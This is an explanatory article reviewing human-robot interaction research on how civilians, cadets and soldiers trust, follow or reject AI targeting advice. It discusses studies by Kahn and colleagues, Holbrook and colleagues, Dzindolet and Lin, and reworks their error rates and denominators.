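# Human-robot interaction studies of how people respond to autonomous agents in military command

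## What the studies measure and the roles they put people in

Military human-robot interaction research examines how people in armed forces work with robots and software that act with some independence. Studies of command look at how people decide when their adviser, subordinate or even superior is a machine. In experiments, a person hears a recommendation from an AI system, sends orders to a robot, takes orders from one, or approves an action that a system has already picked. Many of the methods come from older research on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. These questions have become more urgent for militaries since armed forces began to use targeting software in current wars, yet *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) still describes the evidence on how militaries behave with such tools as limited.

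### One contact on a screen

Suppose an officer on watch sees an unidentified contact on a radar display, and software labels it hostile. The officer has their own view, based on the contact's speed, height and heading, and has perhaps half a minute to act.

The software is an *agent* in the broad sense of a robot or software system that recommends, decides or acts with some independence. If it only informs or recommends, and the officer decides, it is also a *decision-support system*. Researchers set different limits on what counts as an agent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, require that an agent perceive, reason and act within its environment. They kept 133 of about 6,000 papers and left out studies in which people merely used an AI-supported tool. By that standard, software that prints "hostile" beside a contact is a borderline case.

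*Trust* is the officer's willingness to depend on the agent when the outcome is uncertain and matters. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as an attitude. Beliefs about the agent shape this attitude, which in turn shapes the officer's intentions, and those intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

The officer's behaviour is a separate matter. *Compliance* means acting as the agent recommends or orders, such as treating a contact as hostile when the agent labels it "hostile". *Reliance* means leaving the agent unchecked while it raises no alarm, such as turning to the radio because the display is quiet. Meyer drew this distinction for warning systems in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, but usage varies. Lee and See call any use of automation "reliance", and some psychologists call both behaviours "dependence".

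### Why a questionnaire and a compliance rate can disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and compliance by counting decisions. An officer may rate the software six out of seven and still overrule it on a contact they have seen themselves. Another may rate it poorly and follow it anyway, because standing orders require it or there is no time to check. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that affect whether people act on their trust. They add that trust tends to matter less in stable, procedure-based hierarchies, a description that fits a peacetime headquarters much better than combat.

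People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the correlations between the two across people and found them quite low on average. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience, along with trust, as factors that contribute to dependence. The relation can even be the reverse of what one would expect. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

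In a military example from Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets and a comparison group of young civilians had almost the same average score on an index of trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59. But after hearing advice, the cadets changed their first answer in 14% of trials and the civilians in 23%. (The paper's running text gives lower figures for this *switch rate*, 6.5% and 11.6%, in much the same proportion.) The groups switched at different rates despite similar trust scores partly because the index covered AI in general, while the advice was about identifying aircraft. The cadets were better at that task, so they had less reason to change an answer.

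Studies also need to measure compliance and reliance separately. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steady a drifting ball with a joystick while reporting when a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range. Some students had a voice alarm to help with the gauge. Over 80 trials, half of them with a real failure, one version of the alarm gave 32 false alarms and no misses, while another missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

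In the false-alarm version, 40 of 72 alarms (about 56%) are true and silence is always correct, so an ideal operator should check every alarm and ignore the gauge the rest of the time. In the miss-prone version, every alarm is true but only 40 of 72 silences are correct, so the operator should obey alarms and watch the gauge when it is quiet.

Students with the miss-prone alarm agreed with all of the true alarms and with only 5% of the misses. Students with the false-alarm version agreed with 35% of the false alarms, so they had learned some caution. But their joystick work was worse than that of a group with a perfect alarm, even on trials with no failure and no alarm. Apparently they kept glancing at a gauge they could safely have ignored. The groups were small, with about eight students each. If the pattern holds, software that labels too many contacts hostile will distract the officer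 during quiet periods too. In another experiment with students, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to the warnings' validity but kept responding to invalid ones until the end.

### How much trust is right

*Calibrated trust* rises and falls with how reliable the agent is in the situation at hand. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

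An average trust score can look right even when trust is poorly matched to the system in particular cases. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely trust tracks changes in capability. An officer's trust has poor resolution if their rating slips only from 5.5 to 5 when the software's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%. They also add *specificity*, which describes whether trust applies to one function of a system or the whole of it, and whether it follows the system's performance from moment to moment or only over the long run. An officer may be right to trust the software with aircraft but doubt it with small boats, or to trust it until someone starts jamming the radar.

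Researchers cannot match a single trust score to a single accuracy figure, however they define trust, because five points out of seven do not convert into 85% reliability. They can instead vary the agent's reliability and see whether trust changes with it, or look at behaviour and count the mistakes.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is following an agent's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, a misplaced form of compliance, as when the software labels an airliner hostile and the officer agrees. Failing to act is an error of omission, a misplaced form of reliance, as when the software gives no warning of an attacker and the officer doesn't respond to the threat. Experiments that give advice on every trial can measure only errors of commission, a limit that Kahn and colleagues acknowledge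 in their own design.

The classic experiments come from aviation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The magazine reports that students with the aid had far lower response rates than those with only the flight instruments. People also miss things without automation, so a study needs this comparison to isolate the aid's effect. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared performance on identical events with and without an aid, and attributed the omission errors to the aid's presence. It also found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it did not err. Whether the aid helps or hurts overall depends on how often it fails.

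*Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an agent's advice when one would do better to follow it, or would accept it from a human. It is harder to identify than automation bias because an officer who ignores good advice may distrust algorithms, or may simply feel sure of their first answer and would have ignored a human analyst too. Separating these explanations requires a comparison group that gets the same advice from a person. Strong automation bias leaves little room for aversion, but as Kahn and colleagues point out, someone free of automation bias is not necessarily averse.

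### Counting the errors

In an invented example, an officer working alone correctly classifies 70 of 100 contacts as hostile or friendly, and an aid correctly classifies 85. Both are right on 60 contacts, only the aid on 25, only the officer on 10, and neither on 5, which is about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Because there are only two possible labels, the aid's advice contradicts the officer's first answer only on the 35 contacts where one is right and the other is wrong.

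This officer is stubborn and gives way in one disagreement out of five, whether the aid is right or wrong. The table uses the same names as Kahn and colleagues for what happens after a disagreement.

| | Aid right (85 contacts) | Aid wrong (15 contacts) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the first answer | 60 | 5 |
| Advice contradicts it, officer follows | 5 (correct use) | 2 (automation bias) |
| Advice contradicts it, officer rejects | 20 (algorithm aversion) | 8 (correct rejection) |

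An officer can rarely follow wrong advice and still waste most of what the aid has to offer. This officer makes only two errors of automation bias in 100 contacts, but the final score is 60 + 5 + 8 = 73, barely better than working alone and well below the 85 that the aid achieves by itself. A colleague who always deferred to the aid would make ten such errors and still score 85. An officer who could tell good advice from bad would score 95.

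The officer's stubbornness could still be justified, because the table counts all mistakes as equally bad. In air defence they are not, since firing on an airliner and letting an attacker through have different consequences. Judging the officer fairly would require counting the two kinds of mistake separately and weighting each by the harm it does.

The rate itself depends on what goes underneath it:

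| Denominator | Wrong-advice errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All contacts | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Contacts where the advice contradicts the first answer | 2 of 35 | 6% |
| Contacts where the advice is wrong | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Contacts where the advice is wrong and contradicts the first answer | 2 of 10 | 20% |

The same officer's rate for this error varies tenfold depending on the denominator. Dividing by all contacts shows how often the officer makes the error in a day's work. Dividing by the ten contacts where the officer had the right answer but received wrong advice shows how easily the officer gives up a right answer, which is closer to what people mean by bias. The experimenter also limits the all-contacts rate by choosing how much of the advice is wrong. Here the rate cannot exceed 10%, but if half of the advice were wrong, the limit would rise to about 35% with no change in the officer.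 Rates from two experiments with different shares of wrong advice are therefore not comparable unless someone has reworked the denominators.

The row of matching answers can also distort the counts. On five contacts, the officer and the aid were both wrong. A researcher who counts every final answer that agrees with wrong advice will report 7 errors out of 15, or 47%, although the officer would have made five of those errors alone. If "following" instead means "switching", and everyone who does not switch is counted as rejecting the advice, the 60 contacts where the officer was right from the start and heard right advice raise the aversion count from 20 to 80.

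Something like this seems to have happened in the West Point data. Kahn and colleagues report 229 cases of algorithm aversion in 516 cadet trials. The study was designed so that only about half of the advice was correct, and the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice can hardly have contradicted them 229 times. In many of those cases, the cadet probably already had the right answer. The automation-bias rate also depends on which trials are counted, rising from 3.9% of all 516 trials to a predicted 8.3% in a regression restricted to trials with wrong advice.

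### Commander, subordinate and reviewer

The officer with the radar display is in the *commander role*, in which the person starts the decision, makes it and can stop it, while the agent advises or carries out orders. In the *subordinate role*, the experimenters introduce the agent as higher in rank or authority. The agent starts the process by giving an instruction, and the person can stop it only by refusing. In the *reviewer role*, the agent has already chosen, and the person approves, rejects or vetoes the choice.

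When a person reviews an agent's proposed action, the system may wait for their approval or go ahead unless they object. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes missile defence that uses the second arrangement. The operator can override the system up to a critical time limit, after which the defences act automatically. Failing to respond therefore has the same effect as consenting, even if the operator froze or was looking at another screen.

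Barnes and colleagues define a software agent as always subordinate to its human supervisor, much as a soldier is subordinate to a commander. Experiments that put a robot in charge therefore study an arrangement that this definition rules out. They are still useful because they show how much obedience comes from the position of authority and how much from the human who normally holds it.

The boundary between commanding and reviewing is less firm than the definitions suggest. An officer who receives one recommended target and a button marked "approve" is formally a commander but works much more like a reviewer. Kahn and colleagues cite scholars who fear this shift from active decision-maker to passive recipient of the algorithm's output.

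Command also involves more than making decisions. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which lists five elements of command: responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. The doctrine treats control more narrowly, as authority over part of what subordinate organisations do in carrying out orders. By this definition of command, very few participants in the experiments are commanders. A student with a joystick is an operator, and a cadet who identifies an aircraft and then hears a second opinion is an advisee. Neither has troops to lead or will answer to an inquiry for a mistake. Experiments that put someone in the commander role usually reproduce only decision-making, so their results should not be treated as evidence about the other four elements.

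### Social actors and hidden operators

The usual reason to expect a robot's rank or manners to affect compliance is the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, associated with Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass. It holds that people apply to machines the social habits they have formed with other people, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Lee and See build on this work. One of their examples is that dominant users tend to prefer software that says "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tend to prefer "Perhaps you should do this".

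If the hypothesis is right, an order from a robot with a senior title should influence people more than the same order from a robot without one, and an apology after a mistake should restore some trust. These results would not show that people treat a machine exactly as they would treat a person in the same position. Testing that stronger claim requires a matching condition in which a human gives the same order in the same words.

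These studies need robots that can converse, command and apologise convincingly, which did not exist for much of the field's history. Researchers instead used *Wizard of Oz studies*, in which a hidden person operates an agent that participants believe to be autonomous. The operator speaks through the robot or steers it, usually from a script, so that every participant meets the same behaviour and the same mistakes at the same moments.

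A hidden human operator understands speech and context better than the real system might, so participants may be responding to a more capable system than any army can buy. Scripted mistakes may not resemble the mistakes that real software makes. If some participants guess that a person is in control, they are knowingly obeying or defying a person, so careful experimenters ask afterwards whether participants suspected this. Simple advice experiments do not need a hidden operator, because the "AI" recommendation may be just a line of text that the researcher wrote or randomised in advance. These experiments measure how people treat advice labelled "AI".

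### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory experiments with civilians provide the best evidence of what causes people's responses to agents. Because researchers randomly assign participants to a reliable or an unreliable agent, any difference in compliance is probably due to the agent's reliability. Soldiers may respond differently, however. Lee and See cite a finding that pilots, who are used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did.

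Experiments with cadets and serving soldiers narrow that gap, and researchers can still randomly assign participants within the group to different conditions. Comparisons between soldiers and civilians are weaker because researchers can't randomly assign who attends West Point. A difference between the groups could come from training, the kind of person who applies, or how seriously each group took the task.

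Field exercises add real equipment, tired people and a working chain of command. But they tend to involve few units, and so many things change at once that it is hard to attribute the result to any one of them. Records of deployed systems involve real stakes, which every experiment lacks. However, investigators write long reports about the day a crew followed a wrong label or ignored a correct one, and seldom count the days when the crew and the software were both right. These reports can show that an error is possible, and often how it happened, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

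Surveys can reach people who are hard to recruit for laboratory studies, especially senior officers, and can present the same hypothetical case to hundreds of them. The answers are respondents' attitudes and predictions about their own behaviour. Because trust scores are only loosely related to behaviour, an officer's statement that they would overrule the machine is weak evidence that they would.

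## Laboratory experiments with civilians in simulated targeting tasks

Psychologists tested targeting aids on civilians long before armed forces had machine-learning software. Early experiments compared displays that gave facts about a target with displays that recommended an action. In a more recent experiment, a robot gave the advice, and researchers counted how often people abandoned their own judgment when the robot contradicted them. Most participants were students, and they were commanders only in the sense that they made the final decision.

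### Wrong recommendations and wrong information

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) had participants identify aircraft in an air-defence simulation and decide whether to engage them. One group received status information, which was the aid's judgment of whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. A second group received a recommendation about what to do, and a third received both. The type of aid made little difference when the aid was right. When it was wrong, people who had recommendations did worse than people who had only status information.

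The likely reason is that the aids leave the person different amounts of work. An officer who reads "engage" can skip deciding whether to fire, while one who reads "hostile" still has to decide, and may notice in doing so that the contact is climbing on a civil air route. Checking the advice to engage means going back to the raw data and repeating the whole chain of reasoning, which uses up the time the aid was supposed to save.

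Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, used a "sensor-to-shooter" task, named after the military term for the path from detecting a target to firing on it. Eighteen participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could engage them. They worked unaided, with an information aid, or with one of three decision aids that went further towards choosing the match. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

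Participants made decisions faster with reliable automation than without it. When the aid was right 80% of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with all three decision aids than with the information aid. When it was right 60% of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both types. One possible explanation is that people have good reason to stop checking an aid that is right 80% of the time, so they are unprepared when it is wrong. Because the experiment had only 18 participants, it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

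*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reported a similar result outside targeting, in a cockpit experiment with an aid for pilots whose aircraft were icing up. The aid used either a status display, which describes the problem, or a command display, which shows what to do about it. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots. Inaccurate information made them perform worse than they did with no aid, especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

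Recommendations can still be better than plain information if the aid is reliable enough. Suppose a correct recommendation raises accuracy by 5 percentage points over plain information and a wrong one lowers it by 20. The two kinds of aid then produce equal accuracy at 80% reliability (0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20), and a more reliable aid should give recommendations. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a wrong recommendation does the same damage however rare it is. The sensor-to-shooter results give some reason to doubt that, since people may cope worse with errors they have stopped expecting.

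### Friend, foe and "unknown"

In a series of experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby army post, showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave its verdict. *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) reports that students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err.

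*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (2002), an earlier set of three experiments with nearly 275 students, compared automated aids with human ones, as a test of algorithm aversion must. In questionnaires, the students favoured the automated aids, but during the task they were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one. They tended to rely on themselves in either case. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a "perfect automation" schema, a prior belief that machines don't make mistakes. Someone who holds that belief judges a machine more harshly than a person for a single visible error.

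Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied an aid that sends a signal to a target and waits for a reply from a friendly soldier's transponder. If no reply comes, the aid reports "unknown", which is ambiguous because the target could be an enemy, a neutral or a friend with broken equipment.

How readily a soldier should fire on a target that the aid reports as "unknown" depends on how often friendly transponders work. In a hypothetical set of 100 targets, 60 are friendly and 40 are hostile. If 80% of the friendly transponders work, the aid reports "unknown" for the other 12 friends and all 40 enemies, so 77% of the unknowns are hostile. If only half work, the aid reports "unknown" for 30 friends and all 40 enemies, and the hostile share falls to 57%.

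Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had twenty-four participants do the task with and without the aid. The aid's reliability varied, and the experimenters told half of the participants what it was. They measured reliance by the shift in response bias, which is how readily a person calls a target hostile, separate from how well they can tell hostile targets from friendly ones. Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately. Trust correlated with both reliance and beliefs about the aid's reliability, but those beliefs did not correlate with reliance. This suggests that the aid's reliability is worth disclosing in training, although people who know it may still not act on it.

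### A robot that disagrees at random

The students in Dzindolet's study had seen their aid fail, and half of the participants in the transponder study knew how reliable theirs was. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which people were not told how reliable the robot was and never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

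Participants oversaw a self-piloting drone that visited 12 destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed past for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a tick, which marked enemies, and the other four carried a tilde, which marked civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

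The robot then agreed with the participant's first answer in half of the trials and contradicted it in the other half, in a fixed order and regardless of whether that answer was correct. The participant identified the target and rated their confidence again, heard the robot's reaction, and finally either fired a missile or withdrew.

Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the decision feel serious. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers told participants that any enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so refusing to fire was not a safe option. The robot said that it could process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes and that the decision was up to the participant. Its software did not actually process the images, but no hidden operator controlled it either, so this was not a Wizard of Oz study.

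The first experiment tested whether a robot's physical presence affects how often people give way to it. Of 135 undergraduates, 66 sat opposite a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and 69 saw the same robot projected at the same height and about the same distance, with identical behaviour. Physical presence made no detectable difference.

The second experiment involved 423 American adults, recruited online, and varied how human the adviser seemed. One group interacted with an animated version of the humanoid. Another interacted with a plain device that had cameras and spoke the same lines. The rest had the same device, but it spoke only to explain the task and then showed just its verdicts in a text box.

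| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision to kill reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Change in confidence, answer kept, robot agreed | +16 points | +16 points |
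| Change in confidence, answer kept, robot disagreed | −9 points | −8 points |
| Change in confidence, answer reversed after disagreement | about 0 | +4 points |

The adviser's appearance hardly mattered. People reversed their identification after 67.9% of the humanoid's contradictions, 68.9% of the talking device's and 65.1% of the text box's. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as a modest effect of humanlike conversation, but even that is hard to reconcile with their regression table. Under the coding printed beneath the table, the negative interaction terms would mean that the two talking machines influenced people less than the text box did.

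People switched their answers mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, initial confidence averaged 49 among those who switched when the robot disagreed and 66 among those who did not. Switching left people no more confident than before. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by 16 points, although their answers were no more likely to be correct. In a real command post, that increase might matter as much as the reversals, because a more confident officer has less reason to ask for the target to be checked again.

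### What a reversal was worth

The robot agreed or disagreed with each participant's first answer at random, with equal probability, so its response contained no information about the target. In the first experiment, a first answer had about a 72% chance of being right whether the robot agreed or not. On trials where the robot disagreed, a participant who kept every first answer would have scored about 72%, and one who always switched would have scored about 28%.

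However, the participants seem to have switched more often when their first answer was wrong. If their first answers were as accurate on trials where the robot contradicted them as on other trials, the published figures imply that they changed about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. Switching at the same 58.3% rate whether they were right or wrong would have left them at 46% correct, well below the 53.8% they achieved. They apparently had some idea of when they had been guessing, and the robot's disagreement prompted them to use that knowledge without adding to it.

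For the second experiment, the same arithmetic implies that people gave up 70% of their correct answers and only 62% of their wrong ones, but in the regression wrong answers were more likely to change. Perhaps the more accurate participants were also more willing to defer, or first answers differed in accuracy between the two halves of the trials. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

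Holbrook and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by about 20% in both experiments, referring to drops of 18 and 24 percentage points on trials where the agent contradicted the participant. The drop over the whole task was about half as large, since almost nobody changed an answer after the agent agreed with it. Accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to roughly 63% for final answers in the first experiment, and from 65% to roughly 53% in the second.

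These findings do not show that people would be wrong to defer to a good adviser. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time, a robot is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree on about 35% of targets, and the robot would be right in 69% of those disagreements. If the participant gave way in 58.3% of disagreements, as the students did, accuracy would rise from 72% to about 80%. Giving way every time would raise it to 85%, so with this robot the behaviour that Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust would be too little trust. An experiment would have to include both this kind of robot and the one the students worked with to test whether people can tell them apart.

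It is also unclear how participants could have recognised a random adviser. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have inferred a fault because it disagreed with them half of the time. But if two judges make unrelated mistakes on a two-way choice, a 50% disagreement rate shows only that at least one of them is guessing, not which one. The students' average confidence in their first answers was 55 out of 100, so many may well have suspected that they were the ones guessing. The online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

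Twelve trials are also too few to establish the rate. In about one run in five, the good robot in the example above would contradict the participant in six or more of the twelve trials. Participants also did not get the kind of feedback that had turned Dzindolet's students against their aid.

### How much of the effect belongs to the robot

Neither experiment had a condition in which a person gave the same random verdicts, so neither can show that people defer to AI more than to any confident second opinion. There was also no condition in which participants took a second look without receiving a verdict. People almost never changed their answers when the AI agreed with them, but those trials are an imperfect substitute because agreement itself discourages change. Holbrook and colleagues grant that uncertain people tend to change their minds when someone disagrees, but they find it notable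 how often this happened.

They argue that participants deferred because they thought the robot competent, and not merely to conform. People who rated the robot as more intelligent did defer to it more, but they gave those ratings after the task, and someone who has just changed several life-or-death answers at a robot's suggestion has a motive to remember it as intelligent. The text-box condition is better evidence against social pressure. That machine never protested or thanked anyone for changing their mind, and people still followed it about two-thirds of the time.

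The difficulty of the images is a more serious limitation. The task tests memory, because the photograph that stays on the screen no longer carries the mark that participants have to report, so those who doubt their first answer cannot check it by looking again. A real analyst can usually replay the video or ask for another sensor, which gives them a chance to catch a wrong recommendation. Holbrook and colleagues also used pilot tests to choose images hard enough to leave people unsure but easy enough that they would not give up. The reversal rate therefore partly reflects the difficulty they chose, and clearer images would presumably have lowered it.

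A heavy workload is a less likely explanation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. These participants had only one task and no time limit for their answers.

The participants had almost no training, however. They did one practice trial, in which the robot agreed with them, and had no chance to learn how accurate they were. Unlike an expert who knows from experience that they are right nine times out of ten, they had no track record to give them a reason to keep their answer when the robot disagreed.

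No experiment can reproduce the stakes, but there are signs that participants took the task seriously. They said afterwards that they had, and the online study excluded anyone who said otherwise. In both experiments, people were less willing to change their answer from "ally" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "ally", so the robot had more difficulty persuading them to strike than to hold back. An adviser that wrongly calls off attacks might therefore meet less resistance than one that wrongly urges them. Holbrook and colleagues concede that the task was not particularly stressful and does not resemble real threat detection. They call for studies with military, police and medical personnel.

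Both samples were civilian. The undergraduates had an average age of 21 and were 78.5% female, while the online group had an average age of 42 and was 42.8% female. The effect appeared in both groups, so it is not limited to students. The study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it extends to soldiers.

The 23% switch rate among that study's young civilians is not directly comparable with the 58% and 67% rates, which count only trials in which the robot disagreed. Over all trials, participants in the drone task changed their identification about 30% of the time in the first experiment and 35% in the second. The remaining difference could come from the images, the source of the advice or how often the advice contradicted people.

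### Trust in a robot's threat reports

In *Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022), 118 students could check a robot's threat reports against what they saw themselves. Each student played a soldier travelling ahead of a convoy of dignitaries through a simulated town. At each of 24 stops, the student looked at the street for about 20 seconds, and then a robot partner, which the student could not see, reported by text that the area was safe or threatening. Students could view the scene up to three more times before rating the threat, their own anxiety, their confidence in the robot's assessment and their willingness to act on its advice. They never learned whether the robot was right.

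The streets differed in visible danger. The safest had new buildings and one suspicious object, while the worst had boarded windows, smoke and people who looked ready to riot. The robot gave reasons for each verdict. For half of the students, it cited physical evidence, such as chemical traces or the outline of a weapon. For the other half, it cited people's emotions and intentions, which it inferred from posture, breathing or speech. Students were randomly assigned to these groups, and both groups saw the same scenes and verdicts.

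Students trusted the robot more when its report matched what they saw on the street, with average trust of about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 2.5 when it did not. The type of reasoning made no difference to average trust. Lin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with Bayesian reasoning, in which a person weighs a new report against how likely a threat was before it.

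Suppose a robot detects 85% of real threats and raises a false alarm in 15% of safe places. On a run-down street where threats are present 70% of the time, its threat reports are correct 93% of the time. On a tidy street where threats are present 10% of the time, they are correct only 39% of the time. The students were right to be less confident in a threat report from the tidy street. But a 39% chance of a bomb is ample reason to stop a convoy, so low confidence in a report does not justify ignoring it.

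The students barely distinguished between confidence in the robot's assessments and willingness to act on its advice, which had a correlation of 0.94 across people. This could be a problem in practice, since a robot with chemical sensors is most useful where the street looks harmless. The one exception was that when the robot called a safe-looking street threatening, students trusted it somewhat more if it cited physical evidence than if it had read people's moods. This was sensible, because they could judge angry faces for themselves but could miss explosives.

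The figures for mismatches come from very few scenes. Lin and colleagues wanted a believable robot, so it called seven of the eight safest streets safe and seven of the eight most dangerous ones threatening. That left only one clearly safe street that the robot called threatening and one clearly dangerous street that it called safe, and anything peculiar about those two scenes would affect the result. The scenes also had no correct answer beyond their visible cues. The study can therefore show that trust depends on whether the robot's assessment matches what people see, but not that it depends on the robot's accuracy.

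The study mainly aimed to find out who trusts such a robot. Before the task, students filled in questionnaires on their attitudes to robots and automation. One questionnaire measured the "perfect automation" schema proposed by Dzindolet and colleagues. It separates high expectations of machines from all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or is useless. High expectations did not predict trust in the robot (a correlation of −0.07). All-or-none thinking was correlated with lower trust (−0.27), as was discomfort at dealing with robots (−0.29).

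Other attitudes correlated with trust mainly when the robot claimed to read people. A general intention to rely on robot partners correlated with trust at 0.44 among students whose robot made this claim, and at 0.07 among those whose robot used physical evidence. For confidence in robots' psychological judgments, which students had rated beforehand in written scenarios, the correlations were 0.42 and −0.10. Students seem to have arrived with fairly settled opinions about whether a machine can read a face, and those opinions seem to have determined how far they trusted a robot that said it could. Anxiety was almost unrelated to trust, but the simulation was not very frightening, with average anxiety at 2.63 out of 5 even on the worst streets.

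Lin and colleagues suggest that such questionnaires could help armed forces select operators and tailor their training, but the correlations look too weak for selection. A correlation of 0.42 accounts for about 18% of the variation in trust, and each group had only 59 students, while more than a dozen scales were tested. More importantly, a high score predicts more trust whether or not that trust is warranted. An army that selected for high scores might end up with operators who believe whatever the robot reports about a stranger's intentions.

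## Experiments with cadets and serving soldiers who receive targeting advice

The students in the drone and convoy experiments had no training in identifying an enemy, and few will ever control a weapon. Cadets and soldiers prepare for targeting decisions, so they might hold on to a correct judgment when software contradicts it. Training could also make them more likely to defer, since armies teach people to follow procedures and trust their equipment. Three recent experiments tested cadets at West Point, Israeli military personnel and trainee officers in Australia. Participants did not simply defer to the AI in any of the three, but the researchers measured different things, so the results are not three confirmations that soldiers resist AI advice.

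### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets in May 2025 through West Point's required introductory international relations course. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points, and 236 completed the survey. The civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which gave the same task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. From these 9,000 people, Kahn and colleagues took the 702 who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

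Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned immediately whether they were right. They then had ten timed trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. The first five showed enough of the aircraft to identify it, but the last five were harder and could hide one of the three features completely. After each first answer, a message gave a teammate's opinion, and the participant could keep the answer or change it.

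The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described it as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training, and its opinion was either right or wrong, which made eight experimental conditions. In a ninth, participants read that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to revise their answer. The experiment therefore lacks a baseline for how often people change an answer simply because they get a second chance.

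On the easy trials, the automation-bias rate was 3.9% among cadets and 9.0% among civilians. In the regression restricted to wrong advice, which controlled for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues had also predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion, because military training emphasises the use of decision-support systems, but they found no difference, with rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

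### What the aversion figure counts

That second result is probably an artefact of the denominator. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals are close to the number of all easy trials with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easy trials each, and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser, which makes about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The reported total is 516. For the civilians, the same calculation gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592. Advice that is right half of the time should contradict a two-way answer about half of the time, however skilled the person is, which would give only about 260 contradictions for the cadets and 780 for the civilians. The totals must therefore include many trials in which the AI agreed with the participant.

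The regression fits this reading. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in 20 of 258 cases (7.8%) and the civilians in 143 of 796 (18.0%), very close to the adjusted rates. This is an inference, because the paper's tables and supplement do not report how many pieces of advice contradicted a first answer. The table below shows what it implies.

| Easy trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
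|---|---|---|
| Total (reported) | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Changed to the wrong answer (reported) | 20 | 143 |
| Right advice (assumed to be half) | 258 | 796 |
| Did not change, counted as aversion (reported) | 229 | 718 |
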